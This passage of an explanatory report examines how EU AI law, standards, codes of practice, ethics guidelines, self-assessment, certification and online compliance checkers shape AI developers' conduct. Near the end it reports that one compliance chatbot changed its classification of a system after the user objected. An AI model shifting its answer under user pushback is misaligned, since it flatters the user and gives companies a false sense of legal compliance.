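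Article 13 is far more specific than the original demand. The provider of a high-risk system must supply instructions that cover its purpose, its accuracy and how the provider measured it, and known circumstances that could create risks. Where appropriate, the instructions must also include how well the system performs for particular groups of people. If the triage software misses more heart attacks in women than in men, the hospital should be able to find this in the instructions.

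The draft transparency standard, prEN 18229-2, is meant to turn Article 13 into requirements that an assessor can check. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* says it is intended mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The Joint Research Centre expects such a standard to define the information that deployers need to understand a system's output, supervise it and correct it. It also wants the "intended audience", which under Article 13 means the deployer, to be able to understand this information.

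Each step made the demand more precise and easier to enforce, but it no longer includes telling patients about a system's weaknesses. This is partly reasonable, because a hospital can act on an error rate more easily than someone with chest pain. But it works only if the hospital reads the provider's instructions and changes its practice. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people that certain high-risk systems help to make decisions about them, but not to pass on the provider's account of the systems' weaknesses. A woman in the waiting room may know that software ranked her but have no way of knowing that it is less reliable for women.

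### Whether standards bodies should decide questions of value

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 about how this system works for AI. It argued that AI standards have legal effects and touch on fundamental rights, yet the public cannot find out who writes them. It also argued that a few large companies dominate the committees. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and open the minutes and working papers to the public.

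The complaint matters more because standards may settle more than technical questions, as Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) show in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", and their example is an app for detecting melanoma, a skin cancer, with an advertised accuracy of 99.8%. If two people in a thousand have melanoma, a program that tells everyone they are healthy is also right 99.8% of the time. A useful app has to find the two, and will wrongly alarm some of the other 998. How many false alarms are acceptable for each cancer found depends on how much weight one gives to missed cancers, needless operations and anxiety, and engineers have no special authority to decide that.

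In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission pointed to the public controls on the process. The Commission writes the request for a standard, reviews the resulting text and can refuse to cite it. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers, and in February 2025 about a dozen reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of detail and the scope. After a standard is cited, the European Parliament or a member state can lodge a formal objection, and the Commission may then withdraw the reference.

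The Commission also defended industry's role, as industry experts know the technology and companies will use the standards. It cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21. The EU funds organisations for consumers, trade unions, environmental groups and small businesses to follow the work. The small-business organisation leads the working group for EN 18286, and the consumer organisation ANEC has contributed to that standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

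The controls are a good answer to the claim that private bodies make law by themselves. The survey is weaker evidence because it counts people without measuring the hours they can spend or the influence they have, and a large company can pay staff to attend every meeting. The trade union confederation receives about €366,000 a year from the EU for all its work on standards, of which AI is a small part. The Commission's own evaluation found that the length and cost of the process make it hard for such groups to take part. Outsiders cannot check either side's account of who dominates, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed an expert, not who employs them.

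Skipping the formal vote adds to the concern. If a consumer group finds a serious weakness during the enquiry, the Commission may cite the standard before the drafters have dealt with the comment. CEN and CENELEC describe skipping the vote as an exceptional measure and say they consulted the four organisations about it. If the process had not been sped up at all, companies would have had to comply with the Act without standards or wait even longer for its duties to begin.

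The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration by the Commission, according to its decision summary in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). Two days later, the Ombudsman announced in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) that it had still asked for more openness.

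Standards bodies may also leave the difficult questions unanswered. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the European standard on accuracy to prescribe a procedure for choosing measures and thresholds but leave the choice to each provider. Bisconti and Galisai agree that a general standard cannot set thresholds, because an error rate tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a medical tool. They propose additional standards for individual sectors. Bisconti has a stake in this, since StandICT.eu lists him among the experts involved in the draft on transparency.

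If these predictions are right, the company that sells the melanoma app will decide how many missed cancers are acceptable, and an authority may review that decision later. Such a decision is no more democratic than one made by a committee, and it is harder for outsiders to see. The Act allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself if standards are late or inadequate, but in February 2026 it had no plans to do so. Publishing the minutes and the names of the experts' employers would address much of the complaint without taking the drafting away from people who understand the technology. A body that answers to the public would still need to choose the thresholds for medicine, policing or credit.

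### Codes of practice

So far, the Commission has relied on a code of practice rather than harmonised standards for general-purpose AI models. Under Article 56, the AI Office must encourage such codes. The July 2025 code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

Signing the code for general-purpose models changes how a provider shows that it complies with the law but not what the law requires, as with the code on marking AI-generated content. Signatories can rely on the code to show compliance at least until a harmonised standard is available. The Act also requires the Commission to take commitments in the code into account when it sets a fine for a provider of a general-purpose model. Signatories do not get a presumption of conformity, which the Commission describes as unique to harmonised standards.

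Companies have treated these differences as important. Meta declined to sign the general-purpose code in July 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta later signed the separate code on marking AI-generated content, so it did not object to codes of practice in general.

Once a code carries this much weight, lawyers begin to read it like a statute. In its October 2026 study of how companies should allocate responsibility for risk, the European Commission interpreted one of the code's commitments by its wording, context and purpose, the usual method for EU legislation. It also applied general principles of EU law, such as proportionality. A signatory that adopts an unusual reading of a vague commitment may therefore have to defend that reading with legal arguments, even though the commitment was voluntary.

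### Contracts, negligence and advertising

A voluntary text can also acquire force without legislation, most simply through a contract. Amsterdam wrote standard clauses for buying algorithmic systems that distinguish between technical transparency (matters such as source code), procedural transparency (the choices behind the system) and explainability (the reasons for a decision about an individual). A supplier that accepts such clauses must provide the information even if no statute requires it. Amsterdam's work became the basis for model clauses that public buyers elsewhere in the EU can use.

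Contracts could give IEEE 7001 a role that it cannot have under the AI Act. A public hospital could ask in a tender for the features that the standard sets out at level 3 for accident investigators, though EU procurement law would normally oblige it to accept equivalent solutions. EU law also lets the Commission approve technical specifications from organisations such as the IEEE for use in public tenders, but mainly so that different systems can work together, which is not the purpose of IEEE 7001. Usually only the parties to a contract can enforce it, so a patient can do little if the supplier breaks its promise to explain decisions and the hospital does not object.

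In a negligence claim, a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a published standard can help answer that. In *Ward v Ritz Hotel* (1992), a visitor fell from a London hotel balcony with a railing lower than a British Standard recommended. The standard was not binding, but the Court of Appeal treated it as strong evidence of what professionals considered safe and found the hotel liable. Such evidence need not be conclusive, so a company that meets a standard may still have been careless.

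No court appears to have used EAD or the EU Guidelines in this way in a case about AI. They would be less useful than a specified railing height, because a judge could not tell from EAD's demand for a "discoverable" basis what a careful engineer would have built. IEEE 7001 is more specific, but a claimant would have to show that competent developers regard its levels as normal practice, which would be difficult with so little evidence that anyone uses the standard. A cited European standard would be much more persuasive.

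Advertising law applies when a company advertises that it follows a voluntary text. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a company can mislead consumers if it says it is bound by a code of conduct and then breaks a firm and verifiable commitment in that code. Much of the EU Guidelines is too general for this rule to apply. The performance indicators in Article 95 therefore matter, because a company that advertises its adherence to a code with a measurable target can break the law by missing that target.

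In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has applied a similar rule to Google. In 2012 the company agreed to pay $22.5 million to settle charges over its tracking of people who used Apple's Safari browser. The case rested on an earlier settlement that barred Google from misrepresenting its privacy practices. One charge was that Google had falsely claimed to follow an advertising industry code that required members to disclose how they collected data. Google did not admit liability.

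The European directive also covers statements that are correct but deceive the average consumer through their overall presentation. A truthful "complies with IEEE 7001" label on a very opaque product might therefore still break the law.

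## Whether ethics codes, self-assessment and certification change conduct

A company that advertises its adherence to a code can be penalised for breaking it, but an organisation can use EAD or the EU Guidelines without making any public commitment. Critics doubt that such texts change organisations' conduct, and some see them as a way to avoid stricter rules. Direct evidence is scarce. The December 2018 draft of the EU Guidelines included plans for a formal endorsement mechanism, but the final text set up no register of signatories, so researchers have no list of adherents to compare with other organisations. Most of the evidence comes from interviews, disclosure scores, trials of checklists and studies of other codes.

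### The charge of ethics washing

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the AI HLEG, became the best-known critic of the EU Guidelines. In slides for a panel at the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019), in *AI at the service of society*, defined ethics washing as organising and cultivating ethical debates in order to delay, avoid, deter or replace regulation. The argument has three premises:

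1. Companies prefer voluntary codes to binding rules.
2. While experts debate and write the codes, legislators hold back.
3. The principles are so vague that a company can follow them without changing anything.

If all three are true, a company can gain a reputation for ethics and put off the cost of regulation at almost no expense.

There is good evidence that much of the industry prefers voluntary codes. *No red lines* (Klöver and Fanta, 2019) reported that Digitaleurope, a lobby association whose members included Google and Microsoft, saw little need for stricter laws. *Towards a Human Rights-Based Approach to Ethical AI Governance in Europe* (2024) describes a 2023 warning from another trade association that amendments to the proposed AI Act could have "potentially disastrous consequences" for Europe's economy. But the same article cites research that found ten organisations in Europe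 and the United States formally supporting legislation on high-risk AI.

The AI HLEG's draft was open about its commercial aims, proposing to use ethics "to develop a unique brand of AI". In an op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called this the real purpose of "trustworthy AI", which he described as a narrative about developing future markets. But a commercial motive does not make a rule worthless, and Metzinger himself, in a 2021 interview with Forschung & Lehre, called Europe's basic idea absolutely right because ethical technology could set its companies apart from American and Chinese competitors.

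The evidence that codes delay law is weaker. Klöver and Fanta describe one clear case, in November 2018, when the AI HLEG interrupted its discussion of legislation because it feared that the ethics guidelines would be late. Yet the group published its policy recommendations on 26 June 2019, less than three months after the Guidelines, and asked the EU to consider binding rules. Smuha notes that soon afterwards the incoming Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised to propose legislation within 100 days of taking office.

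The Commission instead published a White Paper in February 2020. Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* reports that many members of the group found it disappointing. The legislative proposal followed in April 2021, and the AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Preparing and negotiating the law took most of that time. The Guidelines may have contributed to the delay, but the only documented interruption lasted a few months.

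### What happened to the red lines

Metzinger's main evidence for the charge of vagueness is the loss of the "red lines", the uses of AI that Europe should rule out. According to Klöver and Fanta, he had to define these with Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando. After several workshops they listed autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automatic identification by face recognition, and systems that conceal that they are AI. Metzinger says industry representatives then pressed the group to delete the term "red lines" from the whole document.

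Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC, also a member, gave a similar account and named the head of Digitaleurope, who declined to comment, as a driving force. Companies held 23 of the 52 seats, or 26 counting their lobby associations, while only four members were ethics specialists. *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Haggstrom, 2019) also lends some support. Häggström had worked with Metzinger on passages that the group did not use, and shared his disappointment. But all three wanted a stronger text, and the other side's account is missing.

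The published texts confirm part of this account. In the December 2018 draft, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence discussed the disputed uses under the heading "Critical concerns raised by AI" and noted that members had not agreed on them. The group chose this milder heading before the public consultation began, so the consultation cannot explain it. The table compares the draft with what later became law.

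| Concern | December 2018 draft | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic identification | Raises strong legal and ethical concerns unless existing law or core values clearly justify it | Bans real-time biometric identification by police in public places, with exceptions |
| Covert AI systems | People must always know whether they are dealing with a machine | Requires disclosure but does not ban human-like design |
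| Citizen scoring | Endangers freedom and autonomy, especially if it is disproportionate or breaches fundamental rights | Bans social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated context |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | Supports the European Parliament's call for a binding common position | Does not apply to military systems |
| Conscious machines, machines that act on their own moral judgments, and self-improving general AI | Very unlikely for now, but worth attention because the harm could be very high | No ban; the most powerful models have duties concerning systemic risk |

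The final text moved these concerns from the first chapter to a list of examples after the third. It allows citizen scoring if there is a clear justification and the measures are proportionate and fair. A developer of such a system could easily claim to meet those conditions.

The final text of the EU guidelines describes some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute and not open to balancing, so Metzinger's statement that it no longer contains any non-negotiable principles is too strong. But he is right in practice, because the text does not name any use of AI that always violates these rights and leaves developers to judge which uses do.

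Klöver and Fanta also exaggerate when they write that the section on long-term risks disappeared completely. A short passage remained, with the specific examples in a footnote noting that many members considered them unrealistic. Opposition also came from outside industry. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if the original concerns stayed in. Smuha likewise recalls that opinions on the most controversial points, including artificial general intelligence, often did not divide by interest group.

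After the deletion, Parliament and the member states still banned forms of two practices on Metzinger's list, although the expert group could not agree to call any practice on it a red line. This fits Metzinger's view that such decisions need a democratic process. It also weakens the suspicion that removing the term "red line" from an ethics text would protect companies from regulation.

### Why principles may fail without a profession

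In *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt makes a criticism that does not depend on anyone's motives. He observes that many AI guidelines resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. He argues that these principles work in medicine because of four things that AI development lacks.

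Doctors are supposed to share the aim of putting the patient's interests first, while a developer works for a company whose interests may conflict with those of the people its system affects. Medicine's long professional history has produced detailed norms of good conduct, and the profession has proven methods for turning principles into clinical decisions. A doctor who breaks the rules can lose the licence to practise and face legal action.

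A developer of triage software may accept the principle of fairness and still not know how many patients it is acceptable to delay for each heart attack the software catches early. If the manager decides that testing the software on women's records would take too long, no professional body will back the developer's refusal to release it. The IEEE's code is little help, because developers can write software without belonging to the IEEE. Mittelstadt suggests that governments consider licensing developers of high-risk systems, much as they license doctors.

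The comparison may make medicine look better than it is, since serious misconduct occurs there too. Companies can also face sanctions even if individual developers do not. The AI Act provides for such sanctions for high-risk systems and makes the provider responsible, rather than the individual engineer. Once the Act's duties apply, they answer Mittelstadt's point about legal accountability, but they do not give developers a common aim or settle what fairness requires in a particular case.

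### The replies

Smuha defends the Guidelines as one step in a longer process. The Commission had asked the group for non-binding guidelines, so she considers it unfair to blame the group for producing them. Many binding EU rules already applied to AI, the Commission was reviewing others, and nobody had declared a pause on new legislation. She also argues that ethics and law complement each other, since laws can lag behind technology or be poorly suited to an issue.

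Smuha's argument defends the group well, but it defends the Commission less well, which chose to ask for ethics guidelines before it proposed a law. Metzinger's conduct partly supports Smuha, because he signed the text instead of dissenting and called it the best in the world on the subject.

Floridi gives a theoretical reason for having ethics beyond the law. In *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital* (2018), he distinguishes "hard ethics", which people use to make or challenge laws, from "soft ethics", which concerns what an organisation should do after it has complied with them. If the law allows a bank to use either of two equally accurate credit models, soft ethics could be the reason it chooses the one applicants can understand. Floridi accepts that soft ethics works only where existing law is reasonably good.

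By definition, soft ethics does not substitute for law, so it is not ethics washing. But it gives a company little reason to do more than the law requires when doing so is expensive. One company, for example, lost customers because its sales chatbot disclosed that it was a machine.

*Towards a Human Rights-Based Approach to Ethical AI Governance in Europe* warns against dismissing ethics altogether. It agrees with the EU official Paul Nemitz that "unenforceable ethics codes" cannot resolve conflicts of interest between corporations and the public, but objects that treating ethics as the weaker alternative to law suggests that ethics matters only when little is at stake. Legislators need ethical reasons to decide what to ban.

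The EU later passed binding law that adopted much of the Guidelines' content, so the Guidelines did not replace regulation there. This is the most obvious reply to the charge of ethics washing, but it does not show that voluntary codes would have worked without regulation, and it does not answer the charge in countries that never legislated.

### Whether reading a code changes decisions

The best-known experiment tested the code of another professional body, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven short scenarios on matters such as collecting users' data, code quality and honesty towards customers. The researchers showed some participants the ACM code and told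 them to consider it, while a control group did not see it. They found no statistically significant difference in the answers to any scenario, among either the students or the professionals.

The experiment could have missed a small effect. If 168 people are split evenly between two groups, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.43 standard deviations, a moderate effect. The scenarios were also hypothetical, so nobody risked losing a job or missing a deadline by choosing the ethical option. No replication has become as well known, and the finding still rests largely on this one experiment.

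Part of the result probably applies to EAD and the EU Guidelines too. Their principles are about as general as the ACM's, so there is little reason to expect that reading them once will change a developer's decisions. The experiment does not test other ways a code could work, such as a company training its staff for months, putting a principle into a contract, or making the assessment list a condition for releasing a product.

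*The Effectiveness of Business Codes* (2008), by Muel Kaptein and Mark Schwartz, reviewed 79 empirical studies of company codes. About 35% found that codes were effective, 16% found a weak relationship between codes and behaviour, 33% found no significant relationship, and 14% had mixed results. The studies used different definitions and methods, and many relied on what people said about their own behaviour, so the review gives no reliable average effect. It does count against the claim that codes never work.

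There is less research on the seven requirements of the EU Guidelines. For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the United Kingdom whose employers used AI in their core business. They grouped the answers largely by those requirements. The table shows how many interviewees raised each problem.

| Problem | Interviewees who raised it |
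|---|---|
| Rushed introduction of AI without proper attention to risk | 13 of 15 |
| Difficulty explaining AI models | 13 of 15 |
| Too much reliance on good faith and assumptions | 11 of 15 |
| Need for clearer lines of responsibility | 10 of 15 |
| Blind faith in the compliance of outside suppliers | 10 of 15 |
| Lack of tools for assessing AI | 8 of 15 |
| Conflict between fairness and profitability | 6 of 15 |

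These answers fit Mittelstadt's analysis well, because they describe people who know the principles but lack methods, clear duties and sometimes their employers' support. Seven interviewees thought fines or orders to stop an activity helped at least somewhat to make companies comply, although five worried that fines were too low or not effective enough. The researchers recruited people through their own networks and interviewed no machine-learning engineers, so the counts do not show how common the problems are across the industry. The interviews also do not show whether companies that use the Guidelines behave better than others.

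### What the largest developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures conduct more directly. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score the developers of large AI models on 100 indicators of whether they disclose particular information about how they build a model, the model itself, and how people use it.

In the first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in October 2023, ten companies averaged 37 points out of 100. In May 2024, 14 companies averaged 58. The researchers had contacted the companies beforehand, and many released previously unpublished information. Public scoring can therefore change what companies disclose, at least for a time.

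In the third edition, published in December 2025, the average score fell to about 40 across 13 companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used for training, and the use and effects of their models after release.

Part of the fall came from changes to the index, which had new indicators and covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Even so, the scores are evidence against the idea that agreeing on transparency as a principle makes developers transparent. Six years after EAD and the EU Guidelines, two prominent developers disclosed only about a seventh of what the researchers looked for, and IBM's score shows that much more was possible.

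The index doesn't measure whether the disclosures are accurate, and a company can disclose everything about a model that is still harmful. The December 2025 results also come too early to test the AI Act's effect, because the Commission could not yet enforce the Act's duties on these developers.

### Self-assessment with ALTAI

The AI HLEG produced ALTAI, the final version of the EU Guidelines' assessment list, to turn its principles into practical steps. The European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020) reports that more than 350 stakeholders took part in the pilot. ALTAI is available as a document and as a prototype web tool. The group recommends assigning it to a mixed team, which could include developers, lawyers, managers and the front-line staff who will use the system, according to eucrim's *AI High-Level Expert Group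 Publishes Ethics Checklist*.

Before the main questions, an organisation should assess how the system could affect fundamental rights. Inside Global Tech's *EU High Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (2020) gives an example from this stage, asking whether the organisation has a process to test for and correct infringements of freedom of expression. The list then covers the seven requirements. Its questions on transparency and accountability include the following, in shortened form:

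- Can you trace which data the system used to make a particular decision?
- Did you explain the system's decisions to its users, and do you ask them whether they understand?
- Do you tell users of a chatbot that they are not dealing with a human?
- Can independent third parties audit the system?
- Can suppliers, users or workers report possible risks or biases?
- If the system can harm individuals, have you built in a way for them to obtain redress?

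These questions are more useful than a principle alone because they identify work that someone has to do. If a hospital finds that nobody can report a fault in its triage software, it knows it needs a way to report faults. But the team judges its own answers, and nobody outside the organisation has to see them. A bank could tell an applicant that it rejected her for her income when its model rejected her for her postcode, and still truthfully answer that it explains its decisions and that people understand the explanations.

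In *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI in the Context of Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2021), Markus Borg and colleagues applied ALTAI to a driver-assistance system that was still in development. They found that most of the list applied, though they could disregard parts on human agency and transparency. A supplier alone could not answer the larger questions about society and the environment. They recommended creating separate versions for different stages of development, adapting the list to particular industries, and removing repeated questions.

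This trial shows that engineers can use the list to plan their work, but there was no comparable project without ALTAI to show whether using it made the finished system safer. Most published trials have been case studies of this kind.

*When There's no Fun in Funding*, a guest post on the philosophy website Daily Nous, criticises the idea that developers can add ethics to a product through checklists instead of continuing to question what they are doing. The AI HLEG shared this concern, writing in its draft that trustworthy AI is "not about ticking boxes". A team is most likely to treat a checklist as a formality when a manager wants it completed quickly, and least likely to when it is free to conclude that the project should stop.

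A good result on the list shows that the people who completed it believed they had taken certain measures, but it has no legal effect. The 2019 version states that compliance with the list "is not evidence of legal compliance", and ALTAI predates the AI Act by four years. A provider that has to document a high-risk system could still reuse the records behind its answers, such as logs and test results.

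### Certification with IEEE CertifAIEd

The IEEE offers outside assessment through its CertifAIEd programme, which grew out of an ethics certification project that it launched in 2018, while its experts were still writing EAD. The programme has criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. An organisation first works out which criteria apply to its system, based on the system's use and risks. An assessor authorised by the IEEE then examines the evidence, and a certifier reviews the assessment before the organisation may use the certification mark. The programme also trains and certifies individual professionals.

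An outside assessor removes the main weakness of ALTAI, which is that the organisation can accept its own answers. The assessor might ask the bank for the tests behind its refusal letters and find that nobody had checked whether the stated reasons were correct. Whether they do depends on how they interpret the criteria and how closely they examine the evidence.

The City of Vienna was one of the first to obtain the mark, but the programme's reach is hard to judge because published accounts tend to describe individual holders instead of giving the total number of certified systems. No well-known study compares certified systems with similar uncertified ones, so it is unclear whether certification improves systems or mainly attracts organisations that were already careful.

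A certificate shows that, at a certain time, a trained outsider found enough evidence that a particular system met the criteria for a particular use. It does not automatically cover later versions, and it gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. If the organisation pays for the assessment, the assessor may have a financial reason to be lenient. Two of the 15 people McCormack and colleagues interviewed mentioned financial pressure on auditors to approve compliance, though they were not describing CertifAIEd.

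### Automated compliance checkers

Now that the AI Act is law, companies can also use websites that claim to tell them which of its rules apply to them. One of these sites had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) found 45 such tools and examined 12 in detail: eight questionnaires, two chatbots, and two technical tools that analysed documents or test results.

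The researchers recorded which articles of the Act each tool covered. They also ran six scenarios, including CV-screening software, a shop's chatbot and a spam filter, through the eight questionnaires, which produced 48 reports.

The tools covered how a system is classified much better than the work that follows. Ten of the 12 covered the bans and the rules on what counts as high-risk. Only four or five covered each of Articles 9 to 15, which contain the main requirements for high-risk systems, including logging, transparency and human oversight. A recruitment company could therefore learn that its software is high-risk but not what it has to build. The Commission's checker did not cover these articles either.

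The reports were often vague. On average, 65% of their sentences contained a hedging word such as "may" or "likely". Some caution is appropriate, because how the law applies depends on facts that a questionnaire does not collect. But Tao and colleagues found that the reports often did not specify which missing fact would resolve the uncertainty. Only four of the eight questionnaires produced reports that identified the user's role, such as provider or deployer, although the user's legal duties depend on that role.

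None of the 12 tools visibly checked whether the user's answers were complete or consistent, so a company that misunderstands a term or describes its product favourably can receive a reassuring result. One chatbot classified the same system as prohibited when the chatbot used an older language model and as high-risk when it used a newer one. In another conversation, a chatbot changed its classification after the user objected.

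The study does not show how often the tools are wrong, because the researchers did not establish a definitive legal answer for every case. Many tools are offered only for classifying a system, so they unsurprisingly omit later duties. The researchers conclude that the tools are useful for initial orientation but can create a "false sense of compliance".

ALTAI has detailed questions about logs, audits and redress, but a company cannot use it to determine which legal category its system belongs to. A recruitment company could use a checker to find out that it probably faces the high-risk duties, and ALTAI to find gaps in its records. The company would still have to compare its evidence with the text of the Act, and neither result would bind an authority.
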